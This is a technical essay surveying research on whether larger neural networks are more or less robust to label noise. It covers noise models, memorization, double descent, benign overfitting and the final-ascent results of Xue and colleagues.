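# Does robustness to label noise grow with model scale?

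## Label noise, model size and what counts as robustness

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "dog", or an angry restaurant review marked as favourable. Large datasets need cheap labels from crowd workers, web searches and automatic rules, all of which make mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys 62 methods for limiting the damage and cites reports that put the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, at 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets.

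Neural networks have grown enormously, and it is not obvious whether this makes label noise more or less of a problem, because size has two effects. First, a larger network has more room to store arbitrary associations, including wrong labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When they gave the photographs random labels, the size of network needed to fit them grew with the number of photographs. Second, a larger network can represent the true pattern better. If its features separate cats from dogs cleanly, the correctly labelled cats resemble one another and the few mislabelled ones stand out. The network may be able to fit those exceptions without changing its predictions for other cats.

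Song and colleagues recount that Zhang and others showed deep networks can fit an entire training set at any noise rate. If a network of ordinary size can already fit every wrong label, extra capacity may do no further harm. The question then is how a larger network fits those labels and how much doing so harms everything else it learns.

### Three kinds of wrong label

Two annotators can both be wrong 30% of the time and do quite different damage. Researchers describe the difference with a transition matrix, $T$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an example whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$:

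$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the recorded one. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Here are two matrices for three equally common classes, in the order cat, dog, truck:

$$T_{\text{symmetric}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{asymmetric}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

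Both matrices have a noise rate of 30%. Under symmetric noise the errors fall evenly on the other classes, as they would if an annotator sometimes clicked at random. With noise rate $\tau$ and $c$ classes, every diagonal entry is $1-\tau$ and every other entry is $\tau/(c-1)$. Under asymmetric noise the wrong label depends on the true class. In the right-hand matrix, annotators always label trucks correctly but label cats as dogs, and dogs as cats, almost half the time. A cat therefore receives the label "cat" only slightly more often than "dog", whereas in the left-hand matrix the ratio is nearly five to one. So the overall noise rate can be a poor guide to how well the labels distinguish a particular pair of classes.

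Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, give the example of annotators who mistake a truck for an automobile in a low-resolution photograph. Experimenters often simulate such mistakes more crudely, by giving each mislabelled example the class that follows its true class in the list, with the last class wrapping round to the first. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this circular noise.

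Symmetric noise has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the matrix above, every corrupted label changes to a wrong class. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues) uses a theoretical model in which randomly chosen labels are redrawn at random, so a redraw can return the true class. Redrawing 40% of the labels this way makes 20% of all labels wrong with two classes and 36% with ten. Two papers that both report "40% noise" may therefore describe different experiments.

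A single matrix cannot describe the third kind, instance-dependent noise, because the chance of an error varies from example to example. People label a sharp photograph of a cat correctly but often mislabel a dark, blurred one. Noise in real annotation seems to be of this kind. Wei and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each CIFAR-10 training image. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. The noise rate was about 18% for a single worker's labels, 9.03% for a majority vote, and 40.21% when Wei and colleagues chose a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs. A blend of the symmetric and asymmetric matrices describes the errors fairly well at the class level, but statistical tests showed that errors also depended on the features of the image.

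Human labels are slow to collect, so some researchers simulate them. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a pool of imperfect models on part of a dataset and had them label the rest, so errors were concentrated on hard examples. They then measured the distance between each type of simulated noise and human labels, where 0 means identical. At a medium noise level, their method scored 0.301, a class-based matrix 0.320 and symmetric flipping 0.335. The order was the same at two other noise levels, but the differences were small, and even the best simulation was still some distance from human labels.

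When a model outputs text, the label is a whole answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) creates label noise by replacing the correct answer with one from elsewhere in the training data for question answering, and the reference with an unrelated sentence for translation. These errors resemble symmetric noise because they are unrelated to the input.

### Memorization and early learning

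Informally, a model memorizes a label if it predicts that label after training with the example and would probably not have done so after training without it. This is the definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The formal version, which *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) takes up for its measurements, subtracts one probability from another:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big[h_{S}(x_i) = y_i\big] - P\big[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

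Here $h_S$ is a model trained on the full training set $S$, $h_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained on $S$ without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog". If 90% of models trained with the photograph predict "dog" for it, and only 5% of models trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.85.

Estimating the exact score to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred retrainings for each example. Most work on label noise therefore uses a simpler measure, in which the experimenters corrupt some labels themselves and count how many of the corrupted labels the trained model reproduces. For random errors the two measures nearly agree, because a model would seldom guess the same wrong label if the example were left out of training. For asymmetric errors they can differ. A model trained on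 thousands of cats labeled "dog" may answer "dog" for a cat it has never seen, which is a learned mistake rather than a memorized one.

Networks fit correct and wrong labels at different rates. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that they learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. Liu and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. In the first phase, which they call early learning, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled photographs. Later, it predicted the wrong labels for those photographs.

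Liu and colleagues also explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Under the usual training loss, cross-entropy, each example influences the network's updates in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. At the start the gaps are all about the same size, so the correct labels, which are the majority, set the direction. Later, the network predicts "cat" with probability 0.95 for a correctly labelled cat, and that example's gap shrinks to 0.05. A similar cat labelled "dog" has a gap of 0.95 and nineteen times the influence. Wrong labels then dominate the updates, and the network fits them. They prove that a plain linear classifier passes through the same two phases, so depth is not necessary for the effect. The proof covers inputs with somewhat fewer dimensions than there are training examples, which leaves open how the timing changes as a model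 grows. In practice the result of any comparison depends on when training stops, because a small and a large model may be at different points in the sequence after the same number of epochs (passes through the training set).

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the meanings of scale

The networks discussed so far start from random weights, but most large models in use today have already been pretrained when they are first trained on a noisy dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and forms general-purpose features from them. For the leading systems, this lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, as developers continue training the model on a smaller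 dataset for a particular purpose, such as a collection of radiological images.

Large models encounter label noise mostly during fine-tuning, when they already have most of the features they need and only have to learn how those features relate to the task. Gu and colleagues compared image networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a cats-versus-dogs task, the pretrained networks lost accuracy more slowly as label noise increased. On scans of lymph-node tissue, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, pretraining did not improve accuracy under noise.

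"A larger model" can mean one with greater width, the number of units in each layer, or one with more parameters, the weights and other values that training adjusts. Attri and Guth vary only width, from one-sixteenth to eight times that of their base network. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers roughly quadruples the weights between them, while adding layers raises the parameter count more gradually. Models with similar parameter counts can still behave differently. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that, when pretraining text contained random junk, widening a ten-layer language model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters hardly changed how often its training broke down. Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers made breakdowns much more frequent, though it ended with only 2.5 billion parameters. Those experiments concern corrupted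 text and failed training runs, so they provide little evidence about accuracy under wrong labels, but they are a reason to ask which dimension grew. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, also study density, the fraction of a network's weights that training may change, and find that its effect differs from that of width.

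For pretrained models, scale usually also includes pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in the first stage of training. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share an architecture and a pretraining recipe. Its larger members have often had more compute and sometimes more data. If the largest member handles wrong labels best, the cause may be its parameter count or its additional pretraining.

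### Four measures of robustness

Robustness is just as ambiguous. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's accuracy on a correctly labelled test set after training on clean labels, and $A_{\text{noisy}}$ its accuracy on the same test set after training on noisy labels. Researchers commonly use four measures of robustness.

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-test accuracy after noisy training | $A_{\text{noisy}}$ | Favours models that were better to begin with |
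| Accuracy drop | $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}$ | Favours models with little accuracy to lose |
| Relative drop | $(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}) / A_{\text{clean}}$ | Ignores what guessing alone would score |
| Share of wrong training labels fitted | Wrong labels the model reproduces, divided by all wrong labels | Concerns training examples, so it need not track test accuracy |

Somebody choosing a model to deploy will care most about its accuracy after noisy training. Gu and colleagues use the accuracy drop, which isolates the effect of the noise but depends heavily on the clean accuracy. They found that the drop grew faster on cats and dogs, where clean training gives 97.8%, than on the tissue scans, where it gives 87.7%. Larger models often have higher clean accuracy, so their accuracy may drop more for reasons unrelated to how they handle label errors. The relative drop,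 which divides the drop by the clean accuracy, corrects for part of this but can still understate the damage. A two-class model that falls from 90% to 50% is now guessing, yet its relative drop is only 44%.

Measuring the share of wrong labels that a model fits requires knowing which labels are wrong, which in practice means using artificial noise or a dataset that somebody has checked. Liu and colleagues count a mislabelled example as memorized only if the network predicts its wrong label, and not if it predicts the true class or some other class. Attri and Guth use only random labels and report the share of all training labels that the network fits. In some settings a model fits every wrong label and still predicts new examples well, which theorists call benign overfitting, so a high share is not always a problem.

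A model's score under noise and the number of points it loses to noise can rank the same models differently. In question answering with 40% wrong answers, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports a score of 73.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 31.6 for the far smaller GPT-2, but the noise lowered Llama-2's score by 11.8 points and GPT-2's by only 3.9. The figures are rough, since Llama-2 scored just 52.2 at the lower noise rate of 30%, but the conflict between the two measures doesn't depend on exact figures.

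Researchers hold three broad positions on how model size affects robustness to label noise. Some think larger models resist wrong labels better. This extends the double-descent finding that test error peaks near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, then tends to fall again as the network grows. Others think larger models are harmed more, as in the experiments of Xue and colleagues, where networks of intermediate width generalized best once the noise was large enough relative to the number of training examples. A third group thinks the data and the task matter more than size. They can cite *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), in which ResNet-18, an image network, lost accuracy on the small CIFAR datasets, while ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images, held up with half of its labels wrong.

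## The view that larger models resist wrong labels better

Researchers who expect larger models to do better under label noise think a large enough network can fit wrong labels with little harm to its accuracy, because it has room to store the errors apart from what it has learned about the classes. Most of the supporting results date from 2019 to 2023 and come from image classification or artificial data. Theory from 2025 and 2026 has mostly narrowed the conditions under which these results hold.

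### The argument from features

A neural network's earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer only takes weighted sums of them. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. If the network separates the classes well, images of cats lie close together and far from images of trucks, and a few directions in that space, roughly one per class, account for nearly all of the correct labels.

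Random label errors do not line up with the ten class directions. Suppose symmetric noise makes 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels wrong. The errors form a list of 50,000 entries unrelated to the features, so the ten class directions can reproduce only about 10/50,000 of it, or 0.02%. The noise also weakens the class signal to about 78% of its strength, but it does so evenly across classes, so the true class still scores highest. The network has to use the many weaker directions to reproduce the wrong labels.

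The harm this does depends on how many weaker directions there are, and a larger network has more. Two random directions in $p$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{p}$ (the cosine of the angle between them), which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in a million. With far more directions than images, each mislabelled cat photograph has a direction almost to itself in which the network can store "dog", and a new photograph of a cat has only a small component along it. With about as many directions as images, the images' directions overlap more, so fitting the wrong label on one changes the predictions for many others.

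The best-developed support for this mechanism comes from contrastive learning, a form of pretraining without labels that teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) proves that the resulting features have a few strong directions, which are much stronger than the rest and align with the correct labels. A linear layer trained on these features learns the correct labels and barely overfits the wrong ones. If training continues in all layers, the network fits wrong labels more slowly because the weak directions start out smaller. These results are about the pretraining method, not directly about model size.

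To connect the argument to size, researchers have to compare features across networks of different widths. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) proposes a nearest-neighbour test. For each mislabelled training image, the test finds the most similar correctly labelled images in feature space and checks whether most of them belong to the image's true class. If a mislabelled cat's neighbours are mostly cats, the network still represents it as a cat. The hypothesis is that this happens more often in networks that generalize better.

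*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examines how the loss changes around each training image. The loss was most sensitive to small changes in an image when networks were just wide enough to fit the training set, especially around mislabelled images. Much wider networks fitted both correct and wrong labels smoothly, but they reproduced each wrong label over a sizeable region around the image. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that large networks memorise wrong labels without affecting their predictions on other images, though presumably few new photographs fall inside those regions.

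### Model-wise double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran the experiments most often cited for this view, in *Deep Double Descent*. They made narrower versions of ResNet-18, which normally has 64 channels in its first layer, by scaling the width of every layer together. They did the same with a five-layer convolutional network, which has about 1.56 million parameters when its first layer has 64 channels. The training data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, with between 0% and 20% of the labels replaced by a random wrong class. They drew the errors once and kept them fixed, so that a network could memorize them.

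Training was very long, with 4,000 passes through the data for networks trained with the Adam algorithm and 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 passes, for those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The main experiments used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other explicit regularization.

As the networks widened, the test error went through these stages:

1. The narrowest networks cannot fit all the labels. They learn broad patterns, and test error falls as they gain capacity.
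2. Networks of intermediate width begin to fit wrong labels, and test error levels off or rises.
3. At the interpolation threshold, the width at which a network can only just fit every training label, test error peaks.
4. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, although every network now fits all the wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an informal explanation. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the weights fits the training set, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its broader structure. A wider network has many settings that fit, and some of these predict well despite the wrong labels. Training tends to find one of them, though OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the work, adds "for reasons we don't yet understand". One of Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments supports the part of the explanation about the threshold. They trained five networks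 at each width, each with its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, and combined their predictions by voting. Voting helped most around the threshold, as expected if each network there is distorted by its own errors.

The worst size shifts towards wider networks with anything that makes the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, more training images, or data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies). Noise also makes the peak in test error taller. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau, which grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 a peak appeared even without added noise, and they suspect that label noise is one of several ways to make a task too hard for the model.

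A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $p$ independent, normally distributed features of equal strength, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the labels as closely as possible. Label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ then adds the following to the average squared error on new examples:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p<n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p>n+1.$$

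With 512 examples, the noise adds $0.14\sigma^2$ to the test error at 64 features, $34\sigma^2$ at 528 features and $0.14\sigma^2$ at 4,096 features. The added error falls after the peak, but only to the level of the small model. When all features are equally strong, the smallest-weight solution also recovers on average only $n/p$ of the true pattern, which is one eighth at 4,096 features. Large models therefore work well only if the true pattern lies along a few strong directions, which is an assumption of the argument from features.

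*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) fits random features, the outputs of a fixed random first layer, to 512 examples with 20% label noise, using 40 separate training sets for each number of features. Excess risk, the error above the lowest achievable, rose from 0.034 at 64 features to a peak of 0.33 at 528, then fell to 0.099 at 4,096. The largest model had less than a third of the peak's excess risk but nearly three times that of the 64-feature model, which was too small to fit the wrong labels. A small penalty on large weights removed the peak.

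Double descent is evidence that very large models handle wrong labels better than medium-sized ones trained to the same endpoint. It does not establish that they beat small models, or sensibly regularized models of any size. Nakkiran and colleagues concede that many of the effects they report disappear when training stops at the best moment. Test error can also rise and then fall a second time while a single large network trains, so the choice of stopping point matters even more.

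Newer tests have reproduced the basic pattern. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) trained convolutional networks with 0%, 20% and 60% label noise and found that double descent grew with the noise rate and was absent from test error at 0%. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tested modular arithmetic, where the correct answer is always known. Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger model sizes. Below the threshold, models often gave the true answer for training examples with corrupted labels. Above it, larger models had lower test loss and made more confident predictions.

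In those experiments, a model's ability to memorize errors depended on its architecture as well as its size. A model that shares its first-layer weights between the two inputs gives the same output for $a \circ b$ and $b \circ a$, so it cannot memorize random errors that differ between the two orders.

### Benign overfitting

Double descent describes how error changes with model size. Benign overfitting is a stronger claim, that test error ends up nearly as low as possible despite the wrong training labels. For classification, the usual criterion compares test error with the noise rate. If 20% of test labels are also wrong, even a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of them, so a model that fits every training label and approaches 20% test error has nearly the lowest error possible.

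Mathematicians first proved that benign overfitting can occur in linear regression, and later in classification. According to *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025), it was unclear whether it occurs in classification with noisy data beyond the case of nearly uniform, well-behaved features and weak signals. Theorists understood strong signals least, although stronger signals should make benign overfitting easier.

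The capacity to memorize may also be useful in itself. Earlier theory predicted that overfitting switches sharply from benign to harmful at a threshold in the ratio of noise to useful features, where "noise" means details peculiar to one example, such as an unusual background, rather than a wrong label. Xu and Chen, in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025), object that such harmful overfitting rarely happens in large networks. They attribute the discrepancy to the earlier theory ignoring how these details differ between classes. In their analysis, a network can use memorized details to predict better when the data contain many rare cases. If that is right, a network too small to memorize a wrong label may also fail to learn an odd but correctly labelled photograph.

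### Why a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, asked whether benign overfitting happens in ordinary practice. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it fitted the training set without losing validation performance. They also trained the much deeper ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 160 epochs instead of the usual 90, and its validation loss rose as it fitted more of the training set.

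Existing theory could not explain the difference because it assumed far more parameters than examples. ImageNet has about a million images and a ResNet has about ten million parameters, or only ten per image. Wen and colleagues call this mild overparameterization, where the ratio $r = p/n$ of parameters to examples stays constant as the dataset grows. Under heavy overparameterization, $p$ grows faster than $n$.

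Their model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is $x = y\mu + \epsilon$, where $\mu$ marks the centre of the positive class and $\epsilon$ is random variation of size $\sigma$ in each of $p$ coordinates. Somebody flips a fraction $\rho$ of the training labels. A linear classifier, trained until it fits everything, settles on the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two sets of labels. Wen and colleagues assume that the centres are far apart relative to $\sigma$, and prove three things about error on new, correctly labelled examples:

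- With clean labels, the error shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.
- With flipped labels, it stays above a floor that does not depend on $n$: $\min\{\Phi(-2),\ \frac{\rho}{c\,r}\,e^{-c\,r/\rho}\}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2.3%.
- With flipped labels and training stopped at the right moment, it shrinks towards zero again.

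The proof of the floor starts from the positive examples with flipped labels, of which there are on the order of $\rho n$. A classifier that fits every label puts them all, and therefore their average, on the negative side of its boundary. Averaging cancels most of the random variation, so this average lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{r/\rho}$ from the true centre $\mu$. If the classifier gets the centre right, its boundary must pass between this average and $\mu$, and so within $\sigma\sqrt{r/\rho}$ of $\mu$. New positive examples scatter around the centre by about $\sigma$, so a fixed share of them lands on the wrong side.

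This also explains why more parameters help. Extra dimensions move the average of the flipped examples away from the true centre, which gives the boundary more room to pass between the two. Quadrupling the parameters on a fixed dataset doubles the distance. If $p$ grows faster than $n$, the distance grows without limit, and earlier proofs cited by Wen and colleagues guarantee a small error when $p$ is at least of the order of $n \log n$. Wen and colleagues describe a phase change between this regime and one where the ratio of $p$ to $n$ stays constant, but exactly where it happens is an open problem. A higher noise rate moves the average back towards the centre, because the average is taken over more flipped examples.

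More dimensions do not always help, even in this model. Wen and colleagues simulated a weak signal, with the distance to the class centre only five times $\sigma$, and found that a classifier with 128 parameters per example had lasting excess error even on clean labels.

Their experiments with neural networks support the claim that wrong labels are the cause. They flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of CIFAR-10's labels and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at each noise rate. Validation accuracy climbed, oscillated and then dropped sharply, with a steeper drop at higher noise rates. In another run, with 20% of labels flipped, they discarded every training example whose label disagreed with the network's prediction from epoch 132 onwards. The drop disappeared and accuracy kept improving. A similar filter on ImageNet, applied from epoch 89, had the same effect. The ImageNet evidence is weaker because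 they did not add the label errors themselves, and the filter would also remove difficult images with correct labels.

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to explain by parameter counts alone. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 200 for every CIFAR-10 image, yet it stopped overfitting benignly when 10% of the labels were wrong. The contrast with ImageNet may therefore be due more to CIFAR-10's cleaner labels than to its higher ratio of parameters to images. Wen and colleagues conjecture that label noise accounts for the difference, and they say it is unclear how parameters in the linear model correspond to parameters in a network.

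They also varied model size directly by training WideResNet-16 at seven widths, from one to four times its base width, with 20% of labels flipped and four runs per width. The version published in 2023, *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, is subtitled "Provably Counter Label Noise with Larger Models" and describes the control experiments with ResNets as validating the analysis. The widest network has about sixteen times as many parameters as the narrowest, a range that can show a trend but may not reach heavy overparameterization.

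Their measure is also narrower than the accuracy drop. They compare the best epoch of a noisy run with its last, so they miss any damage the wrong labels have done by the best epoch. A network could overfit benignly in this sense and still be much less accurate than one trained on clean labels.

### What the view implies and what it assumes

These results imply that on a fixed dataset the accuracy drop should be largest for models near the interpolation threshold and should shrink as models grow beyond it. But developers often enlarge the training set along with the model, and if parameters and examples grow in proportion, the mild-overparameterization result gives no reason to expect improvement.

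The prediction also depends on how the number of input dimensions compares with the number of training examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks require many more input dimensions than training examples, and studies the harm that interpolation does when the dimension is fixed. Adding parameters to a linear model adds input dimensions, but widening a network does not. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. A wide network might make up for this by creating its own high-dimensional features, but the proofs mostly do not cover that possibility.

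*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) finds that overparameterized random-feature models reach the lowest error of any size only when label noise is below a critical level. Above that level, a model with fewer parameters than examples does at least as well. This is consistent with experiments in which test loss rises again at large widths, the "final ascent" that supporters of the opposing view emphasize.

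Finally, the argument from features assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to the features. If annotators regularly label trucks as automobiles, the wrong labels line up with a strong direction, the one that separates trucks from automobiles, and a larger model has no obvious way to ignore them. The hope that a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor will ignore the supervisor's mistakes depends on the same assumption.

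## The view that larger models are harmed more by wrong labels

Most of the case for this view comes from a paper by Xue and colleagues, which first circulated in 2022 and appeared at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference in 2024. They trained networks of many widths on noisy labels. In some experiments, test loss followed the double-descent curve as width increased, falling, rising and falling again, but then rose once more in the widest networks, which they call the final ascent. In others, the loss fell and then rose. In both cases, a network of intermediate width had the lowest test loss.

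They argue that earlier researchers missed the effect because they used too little regularization. People who know their labels are noisy usually regularize, so the effect could be more common in practice than in the earlier experiments.

### A network that lets in more noise as it widens

Xue and colleagues first analyse a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise is therefore a numerical error rather than a wrong class. A first layer of fixed random weights turns the input into $p$ features, where $p$ is the network's width. Training adjusts only the second layer, by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on $n$ examples plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger $\lambda$ makes the network respond less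 to its training labels.

Imagine training this network many times, each time with new examples, new noise and a new random first layer. Its average squared error on correctly labelled test examples, or risk, has three parts:

$$\text{risk} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{clean variance} + \text{noise variance}.$$

Squared bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all these networks. Clean variance is how much the predictions would scatter around that average if every label were correct, and noise variance is the additional scatter that label noise causes. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that, in image networks, bias falls steadily with width, while clean variance rises and then falls. Neither rises in the widest networks, so a final ascent in test error must come from noise variance.

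Theorem 3.1 of Xue and colleagues gives the noise variance when $n$, $d$ and $p$ are all very large and there are far more examples than input dimensions:

$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\left(1 + \gamma + 2\lambda_0 - R - \frac{\lambda_0(1 + \gamma + \lambda_0)}{R}\right), \qquad R = \sqrt{(\gamma + \lambda_0 - 1)^2 + 4\lambda_0}.$$

Here:

- $\gamma = p/d$ is the width ratio, the number of features per input dimension.
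- $\lambda_0$ is the ridge penalty $\lambda$ divided by $n/d$, the number of examples per input dimension.
- $\kappa = \sigma^2/(n/d)$ is the noise-to-sample ratio. Doubling the noise variance doubles it, and doubling the number of examples halves it.

At $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, the noise variance is about $0.42\kappa$ at $\gamma = 0.5$, $0.71\kappa$ at $\gamma = 1$, $0.91\kappa$ at $\gamma = 2$ and $0.99\kappa$ at $\gamma = 10$. It grows with width and levels off at $\kappa$.

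The proof helps to explain why. The random first layer gives each direction in the input space a strength $s$, and the network learns a share $s/(s+\lambda_0)$ of whatever the labels contain in that direction. It has no way to tell truth from noise, so it learns the same share of both. The risk is then an average over directions:

$$\text{risk} = \text{average of}\ \left(\frac{\lambda_0}{s+\lambda_0}\right)^2 + \kappa\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda_0}\right)^2.$$

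The left-hand term, squared bias plus clean variance, measures how much of the true function the network fails to learn. The right-hand term measures how much noise it learns. As the network widens, the average strength grows in proportion to $\gamma$, so if $\lambda_0$ stays the same, a wider network learns more of both the true function and the noise. The left-hand term soon gets close to zero, but the right-hand term keeps growing.

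With $\lambda_0 = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.64$, a value that Xue and colleagues use in their plots, the three parts are:

| Width ratio $\gamma$ | Squared bias | Clean variance | Noise variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.270 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.455 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The risk reaches its minimum of about 0.548 near $\gamma = 1.2$. As the network widens without limit, the risk approaches 0.64, which is 17% higher. The noise variance, the closest thing here to an accuracy drop, grows with width even between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, where the total risk is still falling. So a wider network can have lower total risk and still be hurt more by noise.

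The formula gives some final ascent at any positive $\kappa$, although Xue and colleagues say that the ascent needs a sufficiently large noise-to-sample ratio. When $\kappa$ is small, the rise may be too small to notice. At $\kappa = 0.05$, the widest networks are only about 3% worse than the best one. A $\kappa$ of 0.64 is a lot of noise. With ten examples per input dimension, the noise would need a variance of 6.4, while the true part of each label has a variance of 1.

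### Whether the network can fit every label

The theorem assumes that $n/d$ is infinite and $p/d$ is finite, so the network has far more examples than weights to adjust. It can't memorize its training labels at any width, so interpolation can't cause the final ascent. The ascent happens because the ridge penalty stays fixed while the features grow stronger, and therefore gradually stops having any effect. At infinite width, the network is ordinary linear regression on the $d$ inputs, and noise adds $\kappa$ to its error.

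To see what happens when networks can fit every label, Xue and colleagues simulated the same model with 100 input dimensions, 20 to 400 examples, and widths up to 10,000. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, they saw a final ascent at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, but with 20 examples the noise variance rose and then fell as the network widened. With 50 examples, the noise variance also eventually fell at the smaller penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$. So larger networks handle noise better in this model when there are few examples per input dimension and little regularization, which are roughly the conditions under which theorists have proved benign overfitting.

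Adding data did not steadily reduce the noise variance either. At a width of 10,000 and a penalty of 0.01, it was $0.26\sigma^2$ with 20 examples, $1.0\sigma^2$ with 50, $50.2\sigma^2$ with 100, $1.0\sigma^2$ with 200 and $0.33\sigma^2$ with 400. The jump at 100 is the familiar peak at the interpolation threshold, because the widest networks behave like linear regression on 100 inputs, which can only just fit 100 examples. The larger penalty cut the peak to $10.5\sigma^2$. Xue and colleagues call the behaviour complex and say it needs more theory.

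### Final ascent in trained networks

Xue and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-34s and vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR images.

MNIST was divided into 20 parts and CIFAR-10 into five, and one network of each width was trained on each part with squared-error loss, because measuring bias and variance takes several networks trained on separate data. A final ascent appeared with as little as 20% symmetric noise. As the noise increased, the measured variance changed from a single hump to a rise, a fall and another rise, as the theory predicts. But the 20% figure comes from networks that each saw only 3,000 digits or 10,000 photographs, and training sets this small raise the noise-to-sample ratio.

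The final ascent appeared at 30% asymmetric noise when Xue and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the more usual cross-entropy loss and a common weight decay of 0.0005. At 40%, it appeared with asymmetric noise but not with symmetric noise. They made the asymmetric noise by relabeling some cats as dogs, dogs as cats, trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, so the errors fell on images from only five of the ten classes. They define the noise rate as the share of all training labels that are wrong. Taken literally, 30% noise means that about 60% of the labels in those five classes are wrong, and a network that learned them perfectly would call most cats dogs. If the rate instead applies within each affected class, only 15% of all labels are wrong.

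On CIFAR-100, asymmetric noise did not clearly worsen the final ascent. Each wrong label was the next class in a group of five related classes, such as the group that includes beaver and dolphin. Xue and colleagues suggest that the less skewed errors may explain the difference.

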